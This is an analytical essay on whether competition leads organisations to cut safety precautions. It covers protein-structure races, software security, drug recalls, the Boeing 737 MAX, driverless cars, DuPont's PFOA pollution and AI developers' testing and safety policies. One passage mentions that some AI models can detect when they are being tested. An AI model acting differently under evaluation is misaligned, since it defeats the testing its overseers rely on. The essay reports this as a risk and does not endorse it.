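Scientists with a likely rival planned to finish in 11 months instead of 17, but they planned nearly as many checks. An index of six precautions, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing computer code, fell by only 3.4%, and the most important precautions fell by 5% to 10%. A larger version of the survey, with 8,237 researchers in several sciences, had broadly similar results. Only about one in ten of the scientists contacted replied, and people may not do what they say they would.

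An AI developer in a hurry could keep every test on its list but spend less time on each. If it published only the names of the tests, outsiders would probably think it was almost as careful as before.

### How much the runner-up loses

Science isn't really winner-take-all. In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein examined 1,611 races and found that the losing team's paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner's, or 44% of the pair's total. In a survey, 822 structural biologists overestimated this penalty, guessing 59% on average. They also put the chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%.

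Beliefs like these can change how long a scientist is willing to work. Suppose two teams are level, and another month of work would raise one team's chance of losing by five percentage points. Leaving discounting aside, the month is worthwhile only if it improves the result enough to make up for the lower expected credit:

| Citations lost by coming second | Improvement needed to justify the month |
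|---|---|
| 21%, the measured loss | 1.2% |
| 59%, the loss scientists expect | 4.4% |
| 100%, winner-take-all | 11.1% |

Much of scientists' hurry could therefore come from an exaggerated fear of coming second. AI executives may exaggerate it too, since nobody knows what the second-best developer will earn in ten years, and they lack the thousands of past races that scientists can learn from.

Some journals have tried to reduce the reward for speed by promising to treat a paper like any other even if another team published the result first. Structural biologists once went further and usually left a protein to any team that announced it had grown crystals of it. That removed the team's reason to rush the later stages of the work, but the custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, according to Hill and Stein. An informal agreement among AI developers might fail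 in the same way if new companies joined the race.

### Paying for the repairs

After rushed work, later teams often submitted better versions of the same proteins, and these closed about three-quarters of the gap in quality that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. On average, the first improvement took 3.1 years to appear and the best version took 4.1 years, whereas ordinary teams had saved a few months by hurrying.

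The repairs were expensive because a later team usually can't build on the first team's crystals and has to start almost from scratch. At about $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate the cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion when they also allow for uncertainty in the cost per structure. The upper figures are hard to believe as estimates of the harm from racing, because they count every repeated structure as a repair. The lower figures count only repeats that fully made up for the lost quality, but some of those teams might have repeated the work anyway.

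Meanwhile, other researchers had to use the structures that were available. About 35% of the ordinary teams' structures had data too coarse to meet one proposed standard for drug design. These delays may have slowed the development of some medicines, though Hill and Stein didn't try to estimate the cost.

### Ship it now, secure it later

Ross Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* explains why a sensible software company might sell an insecure product. Many programs become more valuable as more people use them, because users can exchange files and other companies write compatible software. As with AI models, the first copy costs far more to produce than later ones, and customers can find it expensive to switch. These conditions favour one dominant firm, so reaching the market quickly matters more to a company than making its product secure.

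Security can make it harder to win the market. A new operating system needs outside programmers to write applications for it, and strict security controls make their work harder. A company may therefore leave the controls out until it has won and customers can't easily leave. Anderson considers this rational in such markets, whatever the character of the people in charge.

Buyers do little to correct this, because they can't tell which product is secure. Anderson compares them to used-car buyers in a market where half the cars are good and worth $3,000, and half are bad and worth $1,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $2,000, so owners of good cars refuse to sell and only bad cars remain. A company that spends heavily on security has the same problem if customers won't pay extra for a claim they can't check.

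The problem is worse when the harm falls on strangers. Anderson notes that someone might spend $100 to protect their own computer but not even $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon. *Information Security Economics* describes an insecure computer as a kind of pollution, since much of the damage falls on others.

But neglect can have other causes. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers who disputed a cash-machine withdrawal had to prove that the bank was wrong, while in the United States the bank had to prove that the customer was wrong. American banks suffered much less fraud and, according to Anderson, spent less on security than European banks because they spent the money more effectively. Who paid for the fraud seems to have mattered more than competition, and a comparison of security budgets would have wrongly suggested that the American banks were the more neglectful.

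Anderson's account of why firms ship early rests on argument and examples, so it needs testing. The best available studies look at how quickly companies repair security flaws. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied flaws shared by several companies' products. They compared repair times according to how many direct rivals and how many companies in other markets had the same flaw. Both numbers affected repair times, which supports the idea that competition speeds up repairs.

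Competition is a weaker explanation for the effect of companies in other markets, since they aren't after the same customers. One likely reason for the effect is that repairing a shared flaw alerts attackers to it, so every other company with the flaw has to fix it quickly. Some of the pressure from direct rivals may work the same way.

Evidence from web browsers points in the other direction. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) studies browsers because they are free to users, and their makers compete on quality while earning money from advertising. Earlier versions reported that companies repaired security flaws faster in more concentrated markets, although the benefit was smaller when one company was very dominant. A company with a large share of users may have more advertising income to protect and more engineers to write repairs. Because there are so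 few browser makers, the effect of concentration is hard to separate from the habits of particular companies.

### Why fast repairs can encourage early release

Neither study of repairs shows how insecure the products were when they went on sale. A company can release a product too early and then repair it quickly, and being good at repairs can make early release more attractive.

Suppose a company would earn an extra $20 million by skipping three months of testing. If the product has a flaw, departing customers will cost the company $1 million a week until it fixes the flaw. A company that needs 30 weeks to do so would lose $30 million and should test first, while one that needs two weeks would lose $2 million and should release now. Competition that makes firms faster at repairs could therefore make them less careful before release.

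This may be fine if a flaw only crashes a spreadsheet, because the customer gets a useful product three months sooner and puts up with some trouble. But a repair can't undo harm such as the theft of medical records, so if most of the harm happens in the first few days, a repair in two weeks is little better than one in 30.

Some AI faults, like the spreadsheet's, can be fixed after release. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every customer at once, without waiting for them to install anything. But it is too late to repair or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it or used it to cause a disaster. A developer used to fixing ordinary complaints within hours might take the same approach to dangers it has only one chance to prevent.

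### Cheap drugs and rushed drugs

Drug companies must also decide how much care to take before anyone is hurt. George Ball, Rachna Shah and Kaitlin Wowak examined 939 drug recalls at 64 companies, according to the Mendoza College of Business, where Wowak works. They found that serious recalls were more common where companies faced more competition from generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing medicines.

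A generic manufacturer can't change a drug's design, but it has plenty of freedom in how it makes the drug. Shah told Drug Discovery and Development that companies might hire less experienced workers, service equipment less often or buy cheaper ingredients. However, a popular drug attracts more manufacturers and sells in larger quantities, so some of the extra recalls could reflect the larger sales volume rather than careless production.

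Competition had the opposite effect on less serious recalls. Companies with more competitors announced fewer of them, the researchers said in *Pressure To Produce Cheaper Generics Linked to More Hazardous Drug Recalls*, an interview about the study. A likely explanation, also given by Medical Xpress (2018), is that managers under competitive pressure avoid announcing recalls when the decision is up to them. If so, a count of all recalls would make competition look less harmful than it is. Counts of minor incidents at AI companies could mislead in the same way, since the companies often decide whether to report them.

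These manufacturers competed on price, so the study is only weak evidence about races to be first. A race to launch a new drug is harder to study because other pressures can cause the same hurry. A regulator with a legal deadline may rush its review even when only one company makes that type of drug. Comparing drugs with and without close rivals under the same deadline would help separate the effect of competition from that of the deadline, but the recall study wasn't designed to do that.

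Covid-19 vaccines show how hard it is to separate the effect of competition from other reasons to hurry. Hill and Stein mention that AstraZeneca accidentally gave some people in its vaccine trial half a dose, probably because of extreme time pressure. Correcting the mistake properly would have meant recruiting new volunteers and starting again. Other companies were racing to produce a vaccine, but people were dying every day, so AstraZeneca would have had good reason to hurry even without competitors.

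Patent law rewards the first inventor to file, so some scholars fear that inventors file too early and do less to refine their inventions. According to Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review new research, it has been difficult to measure whether this happens.

Few good recent studies examine whether competition improves safety, privacy or moderation on social media platforms and app stores, although these might seem an even better comparison because one company often serves most users. The obvious measures are unreliable. For example, if a new platform attracts the people who post the most abuse, the old one will look safer even if it has laid off half its moderators.

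### How closely these cases resemble AI

The settings differ in the size of the prize, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether anyone can check quality before release:

| Setting | Gain from being first | Can anyone undo the harm? | Can anyone check quality before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Moderate | Mostly, but at a high cost | Yes, with standard scores |
| Software | Sometimes most of the market | Flaws yes, stolen data no | Partly |
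| Generic drugs | Small, since firms mainly compete on price | Recalls prevent further harm only | Partly, through inspections |
| Frontier AI | Very large if a lead lasts | Ordinary faults yes, a catastrophe no | Partly, and with growing difficulty |

A fairly small reward for being first made scientists in structural biology hurry, so it would be surprising if the far larger reward in AI had no effect on companies. But a scientist who submits a poor structure risks little more than embarrassment, while an AI company could lose a business worth more than a trillion dollars. That gives the company a reason for caution that the protein studies can't measure.

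These studies probably understate the danger from AI because the mistakes they cover could be repaired. Racing wasted money in structural biology, but later teams recovered most of the quality. The same loss of care would do far more harm if the first serious mistake couldn't be corrected. But researchers know that a poor structure can be replaced, and they might take more care if it couldn't. None of these studies shows how competitors behave when they believe a mistake would be permanent.

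Checking quality is easier for proteins than for AI models, some of which can detect when they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues warned. Scientists rushed even though the archive could score their work, because journals and readers gave extra credit to whoever came first. Better tests of AI models would probably do little to slow a race unless a poor result also reduced the developer's sales or delayed the release.

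## Investigated failures: aircraft, driverless cars and chemicals

Statistics can show whether accidents become more common when competition increases, but they can't show what managers knew or which precautions they rejected. After a disaster, courts and legislatures can force a company to hand over its emails, minutes and test results. Those records sometimes reveal whether the people who rejected a precaution were worried about a rival, a deadline or a cost.

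### Boeing's answer to Airbus

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul plane with engines that burned less fuel. The following July, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 planes from Airbus. It also said it would buy 100 Boeing 737s with new engines, although Boeing hadn't yet decided to build such a plane. Boeing approved it about a month later and named it the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

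*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. An industry analyst it cites estimated that a completely new plane would have cost Boeing about $10 billion, compared with $3 billion for putting new engines on the 737, a 1960s design.

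The new engines were larger and made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The plane had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

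Airlines save money if pilots of the older 737 can learn to fly the 737 MAX from a computer course instead of in a simulator. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million. Avoiding the requirement became a design objective, according to the plane's chief project engineer, Michael Teal.

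The committee traced how this aim affected later decisions:

- In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA or its customers about this test.
- In 2013 managers rejected a backup airspeed indicator because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training.
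- In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Their minutes warned that calling it new might mean more certification work and training.
- In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the plane's tail at low speeds. Hours later it asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign.

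Competition is a good explanation for why Boeing updated an old plane quickly and was determined to avoid simulator training. Airlines wanted cheaper training and could take their orders to a rival. Passengers bore the extra risk without knowing that MCAS existed, much as people in New York breathed the pollution from cars that lenient garages had passed.

Competition explains the reliance on one sensor less well, because the second sensor was already on the plane. Teal told investigators that when he approved the redesign, he didn't know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had responded so slowly. If that is true, he didn't knowingly accept a danger to keep up with Airbus. Still, pressure to save time and money may have made it less likely that anyone would tell him. In 2012, for example, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from testing of the plane's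 electronics.

The committee blamed much more than competition:

| Cause | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Competition | Pressure to match the A320neo led to cost cuts, a tight schedule and the aim of avoiding simulator training |
| Engineering | Boeing relied on one sensor, expected pilots to cope with a system most of them didn't know about, and didn't repeat its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign |
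| Culture | Boeing withheld information, and in a 2016 survey 39% of the employees who checked designs on the FAA's behalf reported undue pressure |
| Regulation | The FAA left too much of the checking to Boeing, and its managers sometimes overruled its own experts |

Many current and former employees dated the change in culture to Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, long before the A320neo. They said costs and schedules had gradually come to matter more than engineering. Boeing wasn't short of money either. Between 2013 and 2019 it spent $60.5 billion on dividends and share buybacks, about six times the estimated cost of developing a new plane.

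The FAA could have prevented the second crash even if Airbus had competed just as hard. In December 2018 it estimated that, unless MCAS was fixed, there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A draft FAA review two months later found that Boeing had complied with the rules, so stricter enforcement of those rules might not have been enough.

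Without Airbus, Boeing would still have saved about $7 billion by updating the 737, and airlines would still have liked cheaper training. But Boeing would have had little reason to hurry and could have refused Southwest's terms more easily. Competition probably made the crashes more likely, though the records don't show by how much.

### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Several companies were testing driverless cars on US roads when one of Uber's killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was walking across a road at night, away from a crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes, with a human operator in the driver's seat.

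The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her, according to Smart Cities Dive. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or something else, so it couldn't predict her path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator was watching a video on a mobile device and didn't see her in time.

Uber had removed several safeguards that might have saved her. It had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking because it didn't work with the driverless system, Streetsblog USA reported. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). The unit that tested the cars had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

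Uber had strong rivals in driverless cars, and competition may have encouraged it to cut corners. But Cruise, which belonged to General Motors (GM), faced the same competition and used two operators per car, so competition didn't force every company to make the same cuts.

More time would probably have made Uber's car safer. The company told investigators that its later software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, Fortune reported. This matters because, in the race models, waiting helps only if developers learn something useful in the meantime.

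Cruise had a serious accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, while it was expanding quickly. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video over a poor connection but hadn't pointed out the dragging. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and a hostile attitude towards regulators. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing its cost and growing competition.

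Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, expanded more slowly. It opened a service without safety drivers to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and spent years there before growing quickly elsewhere. By 2025, Uber had sold its driverless unit, Cruise no longer ran taxis, and Waymo was the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States.

Waymo was cautious and still didn't lose the market, which counts against the idea that a careful company must lose a race. But Waymo had started early and had a very rich owner. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leading team with a larger lead can take more precautions and still win, so Waymo's caution may have been a result of its lead. A cautious start-up with two years of cash left might have gone bankrupt without anyone investigating why.

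The harm from a driverless car is also unusually easy to see. A crash happens at a known time and place, often on video, and a regulator can take the cars off the road within weeks. Driverless-car companies therefore have the same commercial reason to be careful as the owners of nuclear plants. Competition is more dangerous when the harm takes decades to appear or nobody can trace it to the company.

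### Why pollution could pay for DuPont

The chemical company DuPont used a substance called PFOA to make the non-stick coating Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. From 1951 to 2013, it released PFOA into the air, ground and water. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses internal documents from lawsuits to reconstruct what DuPont's managers knew and what their choices were worth to shareholders.

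By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that PFOA didn't break down in nature and built up in the body. In 1981, after a study found birth defects in rats, DuPont monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA. Two of the babies had eye or nostril defects. The company moved female workers out of the unit but didn't warn the public. Three years later it found PFOA in local tap water.

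In May 1984 DuPont managers met to consider whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it and burn the waste, or keep using it without reducing the pollution. They understood that the medical and legal departments preferred to stop. DuPont chose to do nothing about the pollution and later more than doubled its production.

An incinerator for the waste would have cost $1 million to buy and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales put the total at $18.8 million in 1984 dollars, after discounting. They estimated the harm to the health of 70,000 people nearby at $369 million, without counting damage to the environment, so the incinerator was clearly worth buying for society.

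For shareholders, it depended on the penalties DuPont could expect. The largest was a $670 million settlement in 2017, 33 years after the meeting. At the 9.8% interest rate that Shapira and Zingales used, a dollar paid in 2017 was worth less than five cents in 1984, so the settlement was worth about $31 million then. About $474 million more in settlements and medical commitments from 2005 was worth about $66 million in 1984. Shapira and Zingales rounded the total to $100 million.

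If *p* is the chance of being caught and punished, buying the incinerator pays for itself only if

*p* × $100 million > $18.8 million,

which means *p* must be above about 19%. The table shows how much the delay matters. It assumes that DuPont pays the whole $1.14 billion in penalties at once, after different numbers of years:

| Years until DuPont pays | Value of the penalties in 1984 | The incinerator pays if the chance of punishment is above |
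|---|---|---|
| 5 | $717 million | 2.6% |
| 10 | $449 million | 4.2% |
| 20 | $176 million | 11% |
| 33 | $52 million | 36% |

A court ruling earlier would probably have awarded a smaller sum, because prices were lower, so the true effect of the delay is somewhat smaller. Even so, a company could pollute knowing that it would eventually face enormous penalties, and still make money for its shareholders.

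The 19% figure leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation. If managers had expected that damage to cost as much as the legal penalties, the threshold would have been about 9%. Shapira and Zingales argue that managers would have thought punishment unlikely anyway, because it depended on four pieces of luck. The victims found an unusually well-qualified lawyer, DuPont's staff wrote careless emails, a West Virginia court had just created a helpful new kind of claim, and the lawyers spent settlement money on a huge health study. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

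That probably understates the risk as it looked in 1984. The emails and the health study mainly increased the penalties, and another lawyer or scientist might have exposed DuPont differently. Shapira and Zingales acknowledge that nobody knows what chance the managers had in mind, and that it was unclear at the time how harmful PFOA was. A memo from the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard, though it left out important evidence.

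DuPont had a strong incentive not to resolve that uncertainty. When its scientists asked for money to study PFOA in 1991, executives refused and decided to "do the study after we are sued". An AI developer that worries about what a test might reveal has a similar incentive not to run it, especially if a court could later read the results.

### Profit, delay and competition

The calculation for DuPont doesn't include any rivals. Teflon was a trademarked product, and Shapira and Zingales assume that DuPont could charge customers most of what it was worth to them. This suggests but doesn't prove that competition was weak. With or without competitors, DuPont had an incentive to avoid an $18.8 million expense as long as the victims were unlikely to make it pay for the harm.

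The expected profits from PFOA help explain why DuPont's managers didn't want to stop using it, but not why they refused to burn the waste. Shapira and Zingales valued those profits at about $1.1 billion. DuPont could have kept producing Teflon and spent less than 2% of that on the incinerator. Skipping the incinerator was worth it to DuPont because punishment was distant and uncertain, and it would have been just as worthwhile if Teflon had been half as profitable.

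Large profits may have mattered indirectly, because DuPont might have lost the whole business if burning the waste or studying PFOA had drawn the regulator's attention. The more profitable a product is, the more reason a company has to keep quiet about its dangers. US law made keeping quiet easier, because it presumed that chemicals already in use in 1976 were safe and relied on companies to report any evidence that they were not.

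In an earlier summary of their work, *Is Pollution Value Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2017) asked whether such pollution came from short-sightedness, bad management or weak outside constraints. Their later calculation points mostly to weak constraints, since it assumes managers who care about shareholders' long-run returns. DuPont also had enough money to pay for the harm, so the judgment-proof problem didn't apply. Making executives more patient wouldn't have helped much if the company still expected to pay only a small part of the cost.

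The failures at Boeing and DuPont need different remedies. A rule that slowed Boeing and Airbus equally would have reduced the pressure to rush the 737 MAX. The same rule would have done nothing about DuPont's waste unless it also required an incinerator or made punishment faster and more certain. AI companies could face both problems, because they compete closely and some of the harm they cause may be hard to trace for years.

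### Cases chosen because they failed

Investigators write reports like these about companies that failed, and this makes them poor evidence about how often competition causes failure. Suppose there are 1,000 engineering projects, and 900 of them are in a hurry because of a rival. The table shows what investigators would find if hurry made no difference and if it doubled the chance of disaster:

| | Disasters among 900 hurried projects | Disasters among 100 unhurried projects | Share of disasters with hurry |
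|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry has no effect (1% risk for all) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Hurry doubles the risk to 2% | 18 | 1 | 95% |

Someone who read only the accident reports would find hurry in nearly every one in both cases, and so could hardly tell the two cases apart. Telling them apart requires information about the 980 or so projects that didn't end in disaster, which hardly anyone investigates.

Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont partly because it seemed an unlikely offender, being large, respected and known for thinking about the long term. If such a company could profit from serious pollution, a good reputation isn't a reliable safeguard. But they don't claim to know how common this behaviour is, and a single case couldn't support such a claim.

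Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In 2016 a Boeing engineer asked whether repeated activation of MCAS was a safety issue, and a colleague replied that he didn't think so. At the time this was one question among a great many, though it looks like an obvious warning to anyone who knows about the crashes. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA alone found 234,425 emails that mentioned MCAS or the sensors, dating from March 2014 up to the day of the first crash. Investigators knew what to search for because they knew which part had failed.

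Engineers who work on successful planes also raise concerns, and managers overrule some of them. An email raising concerns is good evidence of neglect only if such emails are more common, or get a worse response, on projects that fail. The ten-second simulator test is stronger evidence than most, because Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents before the first crash.

A fair comparison group would consist of similar projects chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. For aircraft, that could mean every new or updated airliner over several decades, whether or not it competed directly with a rival's plane. Researchers could count how often managers rejected a safety feature because of cost or schedule. The people judging the records shouldn't know which planes later crashed. Airbus is an obvious first comparison because it also put new engines on an old design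 in the same contest, without a comparable pair of crashes, although it had the advantage of moving first.

For driverless cars, the group should include every company with a testing permit, especially those that closed without a serious accident. Researchers could then check whether companies cut operators or testing after a rival expanded, and whether cautious companies survived as often as bold ones. The three best-known companies are too few to answer either question.

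The chemical industry already offers a rough comparison. In 1991 the US environmental regulator gave companies a limited period to report chemical risks they had kept quiet about, without facing full penalties. According to Shapira and Zingales, the regulator received 11,000 reports, about four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. DuPont's silence was apparently normal for its industry. To find out whether competition had anything to do with it, researchers would need to compare the number of reports from companies with and without close rivals.

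## What AI developers have done under competition

Investigators could read Boeing's and DuPont's internal records because people had already been hurt. Outsiders know less about how frontier developers make decisions, but they can see how long the companies test a model, which of their own rules they rewrite and which models they hold back.

Each of these acts could have several causes. A developer might cut a month of testing because a rival is about to launch, or because software now runs the same tests faster. It might hold back a model because it foresaw a danger, because something had already gone wrong, or because its lawyers were worried.

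### Shorter tests

OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Later models seem to have had much less time. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed the main safety tests for GPT-4o into a single week to meet a May launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers were getting days for work that used to take months. Both newspapers relied largely on unnamed sources. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned the reports of shorter reviews in its coverage of OpenAI's new safety framework that month.

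The launch of GPT-4o best fits the claim that competition leads AI companies to neglect long-term risk. OpenAI presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference, and it seems to have chosen the date first and then scheduled the tests to fit. Without a rival, OpenAI would have had little reason to choose that date.

The 2025 report has a more innocent explanation. Under its new framework, OpenAI relied on automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews, and software can work through questions far faster than people can. Time per model also falls when a company releases models more often. For example, a company that tests one model a year for 24 weeks spends as much time testing as one that tests 12 models for two weeks each. If each of the 12 differs only slightly from the last, two weeks may be enough.

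But some dangers take a long time to find. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. A tester with two weeks would have missed them, no matter how many models the company tested that year.

Anthropic has changed its testing schedule too. In a history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days past a three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. This gave staff more time for each round, but it also let a model improve for longer before anyone checked it. To limit that risk, Anthropic also required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more chips. Competition isn't needed to explain this change, which may well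 have improved the tests.

### Computing power and staff for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never received close to the promised amount of computing power.

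The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If that total has grown tenfold since then, keeping the promise in full would take only 2% of the present total, even if the team used it all at once.

Competition is one possible reason the team didn't get its chips, since OpenAI needed them to train its next models. But OpenAI also needed them to serve its customers, and it would have had to choose between the team and those customers even without a rival. The team may also have lost influence because one of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever, had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI gave up a safety investment when it needed the chips for other work, but weaker evidence that competition was the cause.

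More recent figures are difficult to convert into a share of the total. In August 2026 OpenAI added monitoring of what its models do, which uses about 20% extra computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Engineers normally measure such overhead relative to the work they are monitoring, so this is probably not a fifth of everything OpenAI runs. Even so, OpenAI is giving up computing power it could have sold or used for research.

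*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others in November 2026. The number alone is weak evidence of the company's priorities, because 100 people would be a fifth of a staff of 500 but only 2% of a staff of 5,000. Their previous jobs are more informative. Most had worked on training models or running them for customers, so the transfers took people away from building models as well as adding them to safety, whereas hiring 100 new safety researchers would not have slowed development.

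Some of that work also serves the company directly. Better security protects a model that was expensive to train from theft, and Anthropic would want that even if it didn't care about harm to the public. Dafoe's version of the rivalry claim is about safety work that doesn't improve the product, and neither company reports separate figures for that kind of work.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

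In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and the quoted part does read like permission to lower safety requirements when a rival has weaker safeguards.

The clause has four conditions, though. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed". It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

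There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If a careless rival's model will explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, someone who wants the instructions can use that model. OpenAI could then relax its own strict filter with little added danger, and the filter would annoy fewer biologists who have honest questions.

The clause becomes a problem if every developer adopts it, because each would then compare itself with the least careful company. An adjustment that adds little danger when one firm makes it could add a lot when five do. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions hold. A company that wanted to release quickly would find it easier to believe that the landscape had changed, especially if it was losing customers.

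The clause is evidence that OpenAI expected to respond to pressure from its rivals, since a company that intended to ignore them would have no use for it. It doesn't show that OpenAI has responded that way.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise in 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever its progress outpaced its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures, regardless of what competitors were doing. The commitment also covered deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and Anthropic kept it in the policy through several revisions.

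It dropped the promise in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", meaning the recommendations for the industry. An appendix lists three situations in which competitors' behaviour affects what it promises:

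| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon develop one | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes its lead is significant |
| Competitors are careful | Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and to delay until it can |
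| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Only models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams count as "highly capable." For now, Anthropic applies the term to models that could achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

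In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a competitor is close behind and careless. The race models predict the most pressure to cut safety in that situation, which is also likely because rivals are now so evenly matched. The promise for a leading company applies when Dafoe's slope is flat and the company gives up little by being cautious. The promise for a world of careful competitors resembles the stag hunt, in which each firm stops if the others do. But it requires evidence that every relevant competitor is careful, so a single reckless developer is enough to release Anthropic from it.

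In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic argued that Anthropic made a massive change when it replaced an unconditional commitment to pause with a conditional one. The critic said that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that in 2023. This seems right to me as a reading of the two texts.

In the policy itself, Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping the promise. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their influence. But it acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it was acting on what rivals might do later.

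Gan's model only partly supports the argument, because restraint by one firm still lowers the risk in the model. But all the firms in it are equally careful, so it leaves out Anthropic's main worry, that careless firms would take the lead.

There are other explanations for the timing. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". The old rules were getting closer to becoming a burden on the company, and a developer without rivals might also have wanted to escape them. Anthropic also said that fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid for models that didn't exist yet.

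The change also came during a dispute with the US government over Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using the models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. This is a clear case of a rival taking business that another company had refused on principle. Anthropic lost a very large customer, but the refusal also won it some customers, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days.

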